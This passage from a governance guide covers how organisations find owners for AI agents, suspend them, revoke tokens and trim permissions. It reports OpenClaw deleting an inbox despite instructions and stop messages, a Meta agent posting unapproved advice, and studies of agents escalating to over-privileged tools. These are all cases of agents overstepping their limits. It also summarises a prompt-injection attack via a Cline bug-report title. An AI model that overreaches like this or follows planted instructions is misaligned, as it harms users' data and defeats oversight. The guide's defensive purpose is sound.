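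The temporary appointment also needs a deadline. *Control 3.6*, from a published set of controls for AI agents in finance, sets time limits for reassigning, archiving or deleting orphaned agents and escalates cases that miss them. A month is a reasonable limit for most agents, since it includes a month-end, when some less frequent jobs run.

People should also agree at the start what happens if the deadline passes, or they will probably extend it. If the search has found nobody who uses the output, the default should be to suspend the agent. The organisation should keep the agent's configuration and records for at least a year, so that it can reverse the suspension if the agent turns out to do an annual job. If somebody does use the output, ownership should pass to the head of the department that relies on the agent most, because an automatic stop would disrupt users' work over a gap in the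 records. The department head can then either keep the agent and answer for it or set a date to end it.

Alon proposes a stricter rule, "no owner, no credential". This works well for new agents, because a team that wants one will name an owner. If a company applied it overnight to agents already in use, the invoice agent would lose its credentials and suppliers would go unpaid. Under the gentler *Control 2.26*, from the same set of finance controls, an agent's access expires unless a person renews it and documents a business reason. But if the owner is missing, the renewal request may go unanswered, and the agent would then lose access without anyone having planned for it. Both rules are worth adopting for an existing production agent once it has an owner.

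Retiring an orphaned agent means revoking its permissions as well as deleting it from a list, because anyone who finds its credentials can use them while the permissions remain. AWS's *Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends first checking what depends on the agent, then removing its resources, revoking its permissions, updating the registry and notifying dependent systems. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of organisations had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired their agents.

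### How to tell personal agents from production agents

A personal agent serves one person, and stopping it inconveniences only that person. A production agent produces something that other people, customers or systems depend on. Who built the agent and where it runs don't affect which kind it is.

Vendors often sort agents in other ways. AWS calls an agent "production" once it has moved from development through a pilot to full deployment. Microsoft distinguishes published agents, whose sponsors typically come from the teams that use them, from unpublished ones, whose creators often sponsor them. These are sensible ways to manage an agent that was formally launched, but people can also come to depend on one that wasn't, for example when a colleague starts copying figures from its output into a forecast.

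Four questions help to establish who depends on an agent:

- If it stopped tonight, who would notice within a day?
- Does any other person, system or agent read its output?
- Does a deadline or a customer rely on it?
- Could a person do the work in the meantime?

An agent is almost certainly a production agent if anyone besides its user would notice within a day that it had stopped working. It may still be one if nobody would, because a monthly job can be broken for weeks before anyone looks for the result. Any changes the agent makes in other systems should count as output. An agent that tidies customer records may never send a report, but everyone who opens those records is reading its output.

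Asking whether a person could do the work instead helps show when other people depend on an agent indirectly, through its user. Suppose a payroll clerk has an agent that checks timesheets, and only the clerk sees the results. The agent is personal if the clerk could check the timesheets by hand before payday. But if there are now three thousand timesheets and no time to check them by hand, the whole workforce depends on the agent without knowing it exists.

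It's best to put these questions to the user and, separately, to at least one supposed recipient. Users may not know who has started to rely on their agent, and some may exaggerate its importance to keep it. If the answers remain unclear, searching the logs or briefly stopping the agent as a trial can help find dependents for the fuller record that a production agent needs.

### Hard cases

Suppose a personal assistant sorts one employee's mail and also writes a weekly sales summary. The employee forwarded the summary to a colleague once, and now a team of twelve plans its week around it. The assistant has become a production agent, although nobody redesigned it. The team leader should own the summary, and the employee can keep owning the mail sorting if someone separates the two jobs. Until then, people should treat the whole assistant as a production agent, unless the employee can write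 the summary by hand and has done so at least once. In that case the team needs the summary but not the agent. The assistant also reads whatever the employee can read, so someone should check whether the summary includes figures that some of the team shouldn't see.

A coding agent on a developer's laptop may hold keys to the company's live systems. If only the developer would miss it, it is a personal agent, though many people would call it a production agent because of the keys. A personal agent that could do so much damage should be suspended soon. The keys need to be handled separately, since other software may use them too. If the agent also does work for others, such as releasing new software every night, it is a production agent.

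The reverse problem arises when many people depend on a workflow that runs on one employee's consent. In the sign-in logs it looks like that employee's own activity, so a reviewer could easily mistake it for a personal agent. Sharing the workflow with the team doesn't fully remove the dependence on that employee. Collab365's *Shared Power Automate flows can still die*, a community site's summary of Microsoft's guidance, explains that each action in a workflow runs under the connection that someone authorised, and that adding a co-owner doesn't automatically move those connections. If the company disables the original maker's account, the workflow can stop even though the team can still edit it. It may not fail until it next has to renew its token, some time after the employee leaves, when few people will connect the two events.

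Such a workflow is a production agent, and its owner should be whoever runs the process. Collab365's *Microsoft explains how teams can harden Power Automate flows* likewise recommends treating a high-value workflow as an operational service rather than a personal automation. Until someone moves the connections to an account that doesn't belong to one person, the personnel department should check with the owner before it closes the employee's account. The invoice agent has the same weakness and still works only because nobody has closed the former employee's account, which is itself a security failing.

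Asking who would notice within a day if an agent stopped does not work for one that runs once a year, perhaps to prepare a tax filing. For most of the year nobody would notice, but it is still a production agent because it is needed to meet a deadline. Its record should include the date of its next run. Automatic clean-up is a particular danger for such agents. Microsoft's *Admins will be able to define rules to automate agent lifecycle management* (2025), an entry in its product roadmap, lists a rule that deletes inactive agents. That rule could delete the tax agent months before anyone needed it, and perhaps after the only person who could rebuild it had left. A rule that suspends agents and tells their owners would remove most of the risk from inactive agents and leave time to correct a mistake.

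### What a wrong classification costs

If people mistake a production agent for a personal one, they may stop it after asking only its user, and learn that others depended on it only when someone else's work fails. If a team doesn't get its weekly summary, it will complain, and an administrator can restart the agent within the hour. But a missed tax filing may bring a penalty that restarting the agent won't undo. Colleagues who lose something useful without warning will also be less willing to register their next agent.

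When a company mistakes a personal agent for a production one, the agent keeps its excess access while people look for dependents it doesn't have. The search also takes time that real production agents need. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 228 professionals, 43% said that handling authentication and credentials for a typical agent took between one and ten days of engineering work. A company that wrongly files 100 personal agents as production agents and spends just one day on each loses 100 working days. Because the mistake breaks nothing, nobody complains about it, and it can go uncorrected for a long time.

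When it is unclear whether an agent is personal or production, the better choice depends on how quickly a mistake would show and whether a restart would fix it. If an agent only drafts text for its user, and only nearby colleagues might depend on it, treating it as personal risks a day's annoyance. If it might handle payments, customers or legal deadlines, it should be treated as a production agent until that has been ruled out. Users who want to avoid a suspension have a reason to call their agents production agents, so whoever decides should ask for the name of someone else who depends on the agent and call that person.

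## Suspending a personal agent

Once an organisation has confirmed that an agent serves only one person, it can usually suspend the agent before redesigning it. If the suspension turns out to be a mistake, one employee has lost some convenience and an administrator can restore the agent the same day. Stopping the agent completely is harder, because one that looks switched off may still have a schedule, a renewable token or a second copy on another machine.

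### Suspension, revocation, deletion and bans

Suspending an agent stops it reversibly and keeps its configuration and records. Revoking a credential or permission cancels it, and someone must issue it again before the agent can use it. Deleting an agent removes it, often along with its instructions and history. A ban is a rule about what people may install or use, and it doesn't stop software already running until someone acts on the ban.

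A proper suspension usually includes revoking some of the agent's access. If an employee closes an assistant but leaves its mail token valid, anyone who has a copy of the token can still read the mail. Revoking the token causes little inconvenience, since the employee can grant consent again in a minute if they resume using the agent.

Deleting an agent instead of suspending it can make its remaining access harder to cut off. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can manage mail, files and calendars. Its configuration file holds every credential it uses, according to a post by the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly covered by Krebs on Security (2026). Someone who deletes this file first leaves the keys valid at the services that issued them and loses the best list of which keys to cancel. OpenClaw's *Uninstall* explains how to remove the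 program, its background service and its data from a computer, but not how to revoke tokens held with outside services. Before deleting anything, users should write down which accounts and keys the agent uses, but not the secret values themselves.

If there are signs that an attacker has used the agent, the company should revoke all its credentials immediately rather than suspend it, even if that makes the agent harder to restore. If the agent's user has left the company, there is also little reason to keep the agent easy to restore, and the company can revoke its credentials as soon as someone has confirmed that nobody else depends on it.

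### Stopping the program and its triggers

Telling an agent to stop does not reliably stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described how OpenClaw began deleting messages from Yue's inbox in bulk, even though Yue had told it to confirm before acting. Yue sent it messages ordering it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote, according to Krebs on Security. Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent.

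Suspension therefore starts with stopping the running process on the machine where it runs. OpenClaw runs through a background service called the gateway, which can keep running after the user removes the command-line program that controls it. A user with several profiles may have several gateways. In remote mode the gateway is on a different computer, so clearing the laptop does not stop the agent.

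The next step is to turn off scheduled triggers, because they can start the agent again. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes agents as durable identities rather than always-on processes, and their schedules survive a restart. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs* explains that scheduled jobs are stored on disk so that they also survive one. A web request or a new Gmail message can also wake the agent, according to OpenClaw's *Automations*. The computer's own scheduler can start it too, and a job set there remains even after the user cancels every job inside OpenClaw.

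Queued tasks are easy to forget because nothing happens to them while the agent is off. OpenClaw can hold an event until the agent's next periodic wake-up. If nobody clears the queue, an agent switched back on after a month may act on month-old instructions, for example by accepting a meeting that has since moved.

### How long tokens keep working

Most agents that connect to a person's mail or files hold two tokens. The access token lets the agent reach the data and expires soon. The agent uses the refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires, so the person doesn't have to sign in again. If someone stops the program but doesn't revoke the refresh token, any other copy of the agent can keep using it to renew its access.

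Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes* gives the periods for Microsoft's tokens. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* gives the figure for Google's access tokens. The figures for Google's refresh tokens come from *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a summary of Google's rules by the software vendor Unified.to.

| Credential | How long it works if nobody cancels it |
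|---|---|
| Microsoft access token | 60 to 90 minutes by default; up to 28 hours where continuous access evaluation applies |
| Microsoft refresh token | Until it has gone 90 days without use; no maximum age |
| Microsoft browser session | Until it has gone 24 hours or 90 days without use, depending on the type |
| Google access token | Usually one hour |
| Google refresh token | Until it has gone six months without use; seven days for some apps still in testing |

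A 90-day limit on a refresh token applies only if the token goes unused, so an agent that runs every night never reaches it. Microsoft also replaces the refresh token at each use without revoking the old one, so an earlier copy may still work.

Changing the user's password does not reliably cancel these tokens. In Microsoft's system, the result depends on the type of application and on which page the administrator uses. If an application can keep its own credentials secret, as those on a server usually can, its refresh tokens keep working after the user changes the password or an administrator resets it in the Azure portal. They stop working if the administrator resets it in the Entra admin center. At Google, a password change cancels the tokens of applications that read a user's mail, except those built with Google's Apps Script.

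An administrator can instead revoke all of a person's refresh tokens, which works for every type of application Microsoft lists. According to Microsoft, the person then has to sign in again to every application they had approved, not only the agent. This is tolerable for one employee. But the employee may sign in to the agent again out of habit and restore its access, so the administrator should also withdraw the consent given to the agent or block the application.

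None of this necessarily affects an access token the agent already has. The service that receives the token usually checks that it is genuine and hasn't expired, but not whether anyone has cancelled it. A proposed standard for a shared list of cancelled tokens lapsed without adoption, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). The UK's Ministry of Justice limits its applications' tokens to an hour, because it couldn't cut off a stolen eight-hour token early.

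With continuous access evaluation, a Microsoft 365 service can refuse an access token that hasn't expired. Microsoft's sign-in system notifies the service when, for example, an administrator disables an account. Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams have had this feature since 2022, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Both the application and the service must support it. CISA, the US cyber security agency, is therefore too sweeping when it says in *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) that Microsoft 365 access tokens can't be revoked at all.

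Support is narrower for software that has its own account. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits it to requests to Microsoft Graph, the main interface to Microsoft 365 data, and to applications whose developers have opted in. It excludes managed identities, which are accounts that Microsoft's cloud manages for the software. Unless an administrator has checked that an agent meets these conditions, they should assume it can keep working for up to 90 minutes after they disable its account. An agent that deletes one message a second could delete 5,400 in that time, so it is still important to stop the process itself.

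### Copied keys, connected tools and sub-agents

Stopping an agent doesn't disable copies of its API keys, which may have no expiry date. O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, and anyone who reached a misconfigured one could read all the agent's credentials. A company that discovers such an installation has to replace the keys, because it can't know who has copied them. If other software uses the same key, as can happen with a developer's coding agent, the company should give that software a new key and check that the new key works before cancelling the old one.

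Connected tools may hold their own credentials. A tool that gives an assistant access to a code repository can run as a separate program with its own token, and any other agent on the computer that is configured to use the tool can keep using it after the assistant stops. Similarly, an agent that operates a signed-in browser may need no token because it can use the browser's session, which stays open after the agent stops.

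Sub-agents usually lose their access when the parent agent's credential stops working, but one with its own key or schedule can keep running. Cloudflare's platform, for example, lets one parent coordinate many long-lived sub-agents. An agent's software can also install another agent. In early 2026, an attacker planted an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and the AI model that sorted the reports followed it. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Suspending only Cline would have left OpenClaw, a separate program, with full access to the computer.

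To check that the suspension worked, an administrator can watch the sign-in and activity logs for two days, which is longer than any access token in the table lasts, and again when the agent's next scheduled job is due. Any activity after the tokens have expired comes from a credential or a copy that the first search missed.

### Stop controls in Microsoft Entra and Google Workspace

Microsoft Entra can disable a single agent identity or refuse to issue tokens to groups of them. Google Workspace lets an administrator pause an agent's access to Google data. The effect of a pause depends on whether the agent is a flow (an automation built in Workspace Studio), a work agent (which has a stored environment for some of its activity), or an agent in Gemini Enterprise.

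| Control | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Entra: disable one agent identity | New sign-ins and new tokens for that agent | Anything the agent does with keys from outside Entra |
| Entra: block token issuance | New tokens for every agent the policy covers | Creation of new agent identities; use of outside keys |
| Workspace: pause a Studio flow | Use of Google data | The flow itself, with other sources |
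| Workspace: pause a work agent | Current tasks and new ones | Changes to its configuration by users |
| Workspace: pause a Gemini Enterprise agent | Use of Google data | Current and new tasks that don't need the data |

Disabling a personal agent's identity in Microsoft Entra best fits the definition of suspension. It preserves the identity and its details, and the agent's owner or sponsor can do it without waiting for an administrator. Administrators can also disable a blueprint, the template from which a company creates agent identities, but that blocks every agent made from it. The token-blocking policies are broader still, and Microsoft advises running them in report-only mode first to see what they would block.

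Many personal agents, like the invoice agent, sign in as a person, so disabling agent identities doesn't affect them. If an employee gave OpenClaw a token for their own mailbox, the administrator has to deal with the employee's consents and tokens instead.

Google's pause button can also mislead users, because a paused Studio flow may still run every morning and record errors. When a user pauses a work agent, Google deletes its environment to remove any stored context, so the user should first save anything they need that is kept only there. Google provides a separate option to suspend a work agent, which also prevents users from editing it. Changes to data access can take up to 24 hours, although most take effect sooner, so a pause is a poor choice for an agent doing damage.

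### How organisations restricted OpenClaw

OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and spread quickly among developers and office workers. In early February 2026, the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told their staff that they were restricting it. A Kakao representative quoted in Seo's *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026) said the restriction covered the internal network and work devices and was meant to protect the company's information. Danggeun also blocked Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, according to Bizhankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao*. Neither article reports any instructions for employees who had already installed OpenClaw.

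China's industry ministry took a milder position that week. It warned that badly configured OpenClaw installations could lead to cyberattacks and data leaks, and advised organisations to check whether theirs were exposed to the internet and to strengthen access controls. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that several were also told to notify their superiors if they had already installed it, after which it would undergo security checks and possibly be removed.

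The restrictions varied. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's longer text, describes some notices that only required approval before use and others that covered personal phones on the company's network. Meanwhile, Tencent and JD.com were launching their own OpenClaw apps, and several local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built on it.

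CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* gave the most useful instructions for existing users. It told anyone who had used OpenClaw, even briefly, to disconnect it from all accounts immediately and notify the security team. The team would then help them replace tokens and keys, check the device and review its access. These steps deal with the credentials as well as the program, and the alert doesn't ask staff to delete anything before the security team has seen it. Ordering staff only to uninstall the agent would probably have left many tokens valid.

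There is little evidence of what the restrictions achieved. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* says that use kept growing despite the warnings, but this refers to OpenClaw's general popularity, not its use inside the companies that restricted it. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that people in China began selling uninstallation services on resale platforms, so some users evidently wanted to remove OpenClaw and couldn't easily do it themselves. These sales don't show how many users removed it because of an official notice, or whether the people they paid also cancelled the tokens. None of these reports compares the number of installations before and after a restriction.

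### The risk of driving agents into hiding

Many security specialists think that blocking agents makes matters worse. Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025), who work at Google Cloud, argue in *Blocking shadow agents won’t work. Here’s a more secure way forward* that people will use whatever helps them most, so a company that blocks agents will have more of them in places it can't see. They recommend education and approved agents with safeguards instead. Microsoft similarly warns that teams may move to generic accounts if administrators block agent identities.

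The argument that blocking agents increases hidden use is plausible, but neither company offers measurements to support it. Chuvakin and Kaganovich say that blocking earlier AI tools often had this effect, and only "presume" that the same will happen with agents. Their three examples are hypothetical, and Google sells the kind of approved agent they recommend. The 2025 study in which most people had avoided revealing their use of AI shows that concealment is common, but not that blocking increases it. OpenClaw's growth is also weak evidence, because the product was new and would probably have spread without bans.

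Still, a company doesn't need proof to take the risk seriously. An employee whose assistant saved an hour a day has a good reason to look for a replacement. If the company has blocked new consents, the replacement might work through a signed-in browser, or the employee might forward work mail to a private account and run an agent there. Either way, the company would know less about the replacement than it knew about the agent it stopped.

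The objection is stronger against an open-ended ban than against suspending one agent. A company that suspends an agent can tell its user who will decide about the agent, by what date and what would need to change. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* similarly recommends a clear, conservative policy on personal agents, with limited pilots on separate devices and with separate accounts. It also recommends that companies recruit their enthusiasts to test the safeguards, since they will experiment whatever the rules are. Nobody seems to have tested whether this approach reduces hidden use, but it costs little and gives employees a reason to come forward.

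An approved alternative should also do the work that the suspended agent did, or people won't switch to it. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* lists several candidates that existed by March 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a business version of Perplexity's agent, and NemoClaw, a set of services from Nvidia meant to make OpenClaw safer. An approved agent can still cause harm, and one with a person's full permissions can do as much damage as the agent it replaces. The same article reports that one of Meta's in-house agents posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, and staff gained access to sensitive company and customer data.

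Suspensions should be short because long ones may lead people to hide their agents, but that risk doesn't justify leaving an agent with access it doesn't need. Anyone who reports their own agent should get a decision within about a week. If people who come forward lose their agents for months while those who stay silent keep theirs, few will reply to the next request to register agents.

### Conditions for reinstatement

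Re-enabling an agent identity in Entra restores the access it had before, so any excess permissions return too unless the user removes them while the agent is suspended. Reducing permissions is much easier for a personal agent than for a production agent, because the user can start with none and add them as tasks fail, and the failures affect nobody else.

Before the agent returns, the user and the security team should agree on the following:

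- The user has described what the agent is for, and its new permissions cover only that work.
- The agent has its own restricted account wherever the service allows one. If it can run commands, it also has a separate device or virtual machine.
- The agent has new credentials, and someone has cancelled the old ones. After a compromise, Microsoft advises replacing credentials before re-enabling an agent, or retiring the identity altogether.
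- A control outside the model requires a person's approval before the agent sends external mail, deletes data or does anything else that is hard to undo. Yue's instruction to confirm before acting was only part of the conversation, and OpenClaw could ignore it.
- The user can stop the agent without being at the computer where it runs, and has tried this at least once.
- Somebody has cleared the old queue and checked each scheduled job.
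- The inventory shows the new permissions and a date on which they expire unless the user renews them.

For an assistant that only reads a calendar, all this might take less than an hour. An agent that needs a whole mailbox and the ability to run commands will take longer, and the company may reasonably refuse to bring it back in that form. If the user hasn't asked for the agent back after three months, the security team should ask whether they still want it. If they don't, the team can revoke any remaining credentials and delete the agent, but should keep the inventory record in case a forgotten copy turns up.

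## Recording what a production agent does before changing it

Before anyone changes a production agent's permissions, its owner should have a full record of how the agent is set up and what it does. Rebuilding the permissions by trial and error is unsafe, because each failed task may mean a late payment or a missing report for somebody else. The record can start from the agent's inventory entry, but someone now has to fill in the gaps.

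### Why the record comes first

The record lets an administrator roll back a change that goes wrong, returning to the previous configuration. Suppose an administrator removes the former employee's account from a group, and the invoice agent can no longer open purchase orders. To undo this, the administrator needs to know which group it was. If nobody wrote it down, they will probably grant broad permissions in a hurry, which may leave the agent with more access than it had before.

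A record also shows who depends on the agent. The owner can warn those people before a change and ask them afterwards whether the agent's work reached them as usual.

Recording what the agent does also preserves evidence. If the company later suspects that someone misused the agent, investigators will want to know what it could reach at the time and what it did. Anyone who knew the former employee's password could have signed in to the same account as the invoice agent, and the sign-in addresses might reveal this. Those details may disappear once the company closes the account, so someone should first save the logs where neither the agent nor the people who run it can edit them. Few people should have access to the copy, since it will contain mail and bank details.

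In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology services company Concentrix recommends that teams retiring an agent archive its prompts, knowledge articles and guardrails, and deactivate it without fully removing it, so that they can bring it back quickly. A team that only narrows an agent's permissions needs the same archive, because it may have to reverse the change overnight.

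### What to capture

It's best to first record whatever will disappear soonest, usually the agent's memory, its unfinished tasks and any logs that the system deletes after a fixed period. People should save stored state while the agent is still running, because some agents, such as Google's work agents, lose their environment when a user pauses them.

The agent's memory may explain why it works well. The invoice agent might have noted that one supplier always quotes prices without tax, and a rebuilt copy without that note would reject the supplier's invoices. Memory can also contain an instruction that an attacker planted, so investigators will want the original memory even if the team later cleans it. Unfinished tasks matter because a restored agent may repeat them. If the agent has paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid, it could pay the supplier again after a rollback to the previous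 day's state.

The record should include the agent's instructions word for word, any documents it consults, and the model's exact version and settings. Some teams use a name that always points to the vendor's newest model, so the agent's behaviour can change even though nobody in the company has touched it. A vendor may also withdraw an old version, which makes an exact rollback impossible. The team should therefore keep a few dozen past cases with the agent's inputs and outputs, and rerun them on a test copy after any change.

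For each tool, the record needs to include the account it signs in with and that account's permissions in the destination system. For each credential, it needs to include where the secret is stored, when it expires and the name of someone who can issue a replacement, but not the secret itself. Nobody can restore a revoked key, so a rollback depends on reaching that person, even outside working hours.

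A record of the agent's normal volumes and error rates helps people notice failures that produce no error message. The record should cover at least a month, because a quiet day and the last day of the month may look very different. An unusually low error rate can also indicate a problem. If the invoice agent stops reporting mismatched invoices, it may have stopped checking for them.

After a few days' work, the invoice agent's record might look like this:

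| Item | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Two pages, last edited 14 months ago; they include a check of supplier statements each quarter and a general request to help finance staff who write to the mailbox |
| Model | The vendor's newest version, whatever that is at the time |
| Tools and accounts | Mail, purchase orders and supplier records through the former employee's account; payments through a separate key |
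| Credentials | Account token, which the platform administrator can replace; payment key, which the treasury administrator can replace and a payroll export also uses |
| Schedule | Every night at 1 a.m. |
| Memory | 64 notes about particular suppliers |
| Unfinished tasks | 23 invoices that are waiting for a purchase order |
| Inputs | Suppliers' emails; purchase orders from the buying team |
| Readers of its output | Suppliers; accounts payable; a cash forecast that reads the payment file each morning |
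| Normal night | About 180 invoices, usually between 120 and 260; 4% don't match an order |

Nobody in accounts payable knew about the cash forecast. Someone found it only by checking which accounts open the payment file. A colleague who didn't write the record can test it by trying to build a copy of the agent from it, using invented invoices and no live credentials. Anything they have to ask about is missing from the record.

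### Permissions granted, used and needed

A list of permissions is hard to act on until people separate granted permissions, which the agent's accounts hold, from used permissions, which appear in the logs for a stated period, and needed permissions, without which some job that people still want would fail. Excess access is whatever the agent holds but doesn't need.

The invoice agent holds every permission in this table, which covers the last 90 days:

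| Permission | Used | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shared mailbox | Every night | Yes |
| Read a director's mailbox | Never | No |
| Look up one purchase order | Every night | Yes |
| Export all purchase orders | Six times, each after a failed lookup | No |
| Edit suppliers' bank details | 11 times | Undecided, since staff could do this |
| Pay approved suppliers | Every night | Yes |
| Read the payment history | Once, at the end of the quarter | Yes |
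| Export each supplier's yearly total | Never | Yes, every January |

If an administrator removed every unused permission, the agent would rightly lose access to the director's mailbox, but the January export would fail. The agent would also keep its permission to copy the whole purchase-order database, which it has used but doesn't need.

Some well-known work on least privilege treats use as a stand-in for need. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, by researchers at Amazon, describes a way to rewrite access policies automatically, on the assumption that a policy should allow no more than an application has been observed doing over a period such as 90 days. This is reasonable for software that repeats the same steps every day, but risky for an agent that has jobs it does only rarely. The widely quoted figure that cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, which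 Parkinson and colleagues cite, has the same limitation, because it compares permissions used with permissions granted. Some of the other 99% may have been necessary.

The permissions an agent needs also depend on how it does the job. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a plan may need every permission it includes, even though another plan would finish the task with less access. To match an invoice, an agent could search every purchase order or look up the number printed on the invoice. The owner therefore has to decide which ways of working are acceptable before anyone can say which permissions the agent needs.

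### How cloud providers report unused access

The large cloud providers all offer reports that compare granted permissions with recent use. These reports are a good place to start because they take little effort and cover many accounts at once, but each defines use differently.

AWS reports when an account last tried to use each service, over a period of at least 400 days. The report includes refused attempts, so an entry doesn't prove that the agent had the permission. For some services it also lists individual actions, but only administrative ones such as creating or deleting a resource. If an agent only reads files from storage, the report will show that it used the storage service but not that it read anything. The list of actions also omits PassRole, a permission that lets an account hand a role to another service. The report covers only permissions attached to the account or its groups,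 so it leaves out access granted by a rule on the storage folder.

For details, AWS refers administrators to its activity log, CloudTrail, but says the searchable event history there goes back only 90 days. AWS also explains that the latest use of a key may have been a storage operation that isn't an administrative event. An administrator can therefore see that a key was used yesterday but may not be able to tell from the administrative events what it was used for.

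Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that suggests narrower roles based on at most 90 days of permission use. If a program checks whether it has a permission, Google counts that permission as used. An agent that checks all its permissions when it starts could therefore seem to use them all. The tool also ignores access control lists and doesn't analyse conditional grants.

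Microsoft Defender for Cloud offers a comparison that covers Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that the tool would cover the past 90 days instead of 45 and measure inactivity by unused roles rather than sign-ins. The switch to roles suits agents well, because an agent can sign in every night and still leave most of its roles unused.

None of these reports would cover much of the invoice agent's work, which takes place in a mailbox, a purchasing system and a payment system, so someone has to gather the logs from each. The payment log also mixes the agent's requests with those of the payroll export, because both use the same key. The only way to separate them is to compare their times with the agent's run history.

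### What a 90-day log misses

A job that runs once a year may fall outside the period that the logs cover. If its date is unknown and every day is equally likely, the chance that 90 days of logs miss it is

(365 − 90) ÷ 365 = 275 ÷ 365 ≈ 75%

The same calculation for shorter periods, and for a job that runs every quarter, gives these results:

| Period covered by the logs | Chance of missing a yearly job | Chance of missing a quarterly job |
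|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 92% | 67% |
| 60 days | 84% | 34% |
| 90 days | 75% | 1% |

Google lets customers shorten its tool's minimum observation period to 30 days for some recommendations, but warns that this may make them less accurate. Bourgault recommends auditing the last 60 days of activity before retiring an agent, but this would miss one quarterly job in three. A company would need 347 days of logs to have a 95% chance of catching a yearly job. AWS keeps 400 days of records, enough to catch any yearly job that runs less than five weeks late, but they show only which services were used.

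If an agent has three yearly jobs on unrelated dates, 90 days of logs will include all three only about 1.5% of the time. The dates are often related, because tax and accounting work clusters around the end of the year, so what the logs include depends heavily on when someone collects them. The invoice agent's January export would appear in a February review but not in one done in early December. At the quarterly reviews that Microsoft recommends, an agent whose only job runs once a year would look idle three times out of four.

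Wang and Yadav (2019), in *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender*, acknowledged that a 90-day window can miss infrequent scheduled jobs and work that stops while someone is on holiday. Google therefore uses a model to predict which unused permissions an account will probably need, based on those that other accounts tend to use together. To protect privacy, Google discards patterns that are rare across its customers before it trains the general model. That model is therefore unlikely to have learned about a yearly job that only one company runs, though Google can adapt it to each organisation. Google Cloud says it never recommends removing a permission used in the last 90 days, but can't guarantee that its recommendations won't break access somebody needs.

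A team can measure how well its logs predict later use. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, built access rules from one period of AWS logs and tested them on the period that followed, using 4.7 million log entries in all. One of their measures is the share of permissions used in the later period that the rules would have allowed:

allowed and used ÷ (allowed and used + refused but attempted)

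If the invoice agent uses 40 detailed permissions in the autumn and a list based on its summer logs contains 38 of them, the score is 95%. The formula gives every permission the same weight, even if one of the two missing permissions is for a trivial lookup and the other is for a tax filing. The test is still useful because it shows the team which permissions the older logs missed.

The company can reduce the problem simply by exporting the logs to longer storage from the day the work begins. This doesn't recover anything the systems have already deleted, but after a year the company will have a year of evidence.

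### Permissions used without need

Logs that cover less than a year can miss yearly jobs, which leads people to remove permissions the agent still needs. Longer logs can catch those jobs, but they don't show which permissions the agent uses but could do without, so people leave too many in place.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), the 544-scenario experiment that Parkinson and colleagues cite, shows how agents come to use privileges they don't need. Each agent had six tools, three with low privileges and three with high privileges, and any of them could do the task. The experiment made the low-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. The scenarios were simulated,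 and vendors have since released newer models. But *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), an October rerun of the same scenarios on eight models, found that needless escalation persists, although labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced it by up to half.

Agents also overreach when nothing has failed. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models preferred tools with fewer required inputs, even when they had the information the other tools needed. When asked to handle several items, they tended to pick a tool that covered everything at once instead of using a narrow tool several times.

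Anyone reviewing an agent's logs should look at what happened just before each use of a broad permission. Each of the invoice agent's six exports of the purchase-order database followed a lookup that had timed out. Retrying the lookup a minute later would probably have worked, so the record lists the export permission as used but not needed.

Where a team can run a safe copy of the agent, it can test directly whether the agent needs a permission. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with coding agents to find malicious instructions in the rule files that the agents read. They ran a task with all the permissions requested in a rule file, then removed one permission and reran the task from the same starting point. If the result passed the same tests both times, the task didn't need that permission. The method flagged all 314 malicious files and only 3 of 85 harmless ones,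 at an average cost of 22 cents per file.

A test result holds only for the task tested, as Shi and colleagues make clear. If a copy of the invoice agent has no access to the yearly export, it will still pass every test on a month of old invoices, because none of them requires the export. Testing one permission at a time can also mislead when an agent has two ways to do a job, because the agent can still do it after losing either permission, but not after losing both.

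A language model's list of the permissions an agent needs can suggest questions for the owner, but shouldn't be used to answer them. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, AuthBench, in which leading models both withheld access that tasks required and granted unnecessary access.

### Interviews, calendars and recovery plans

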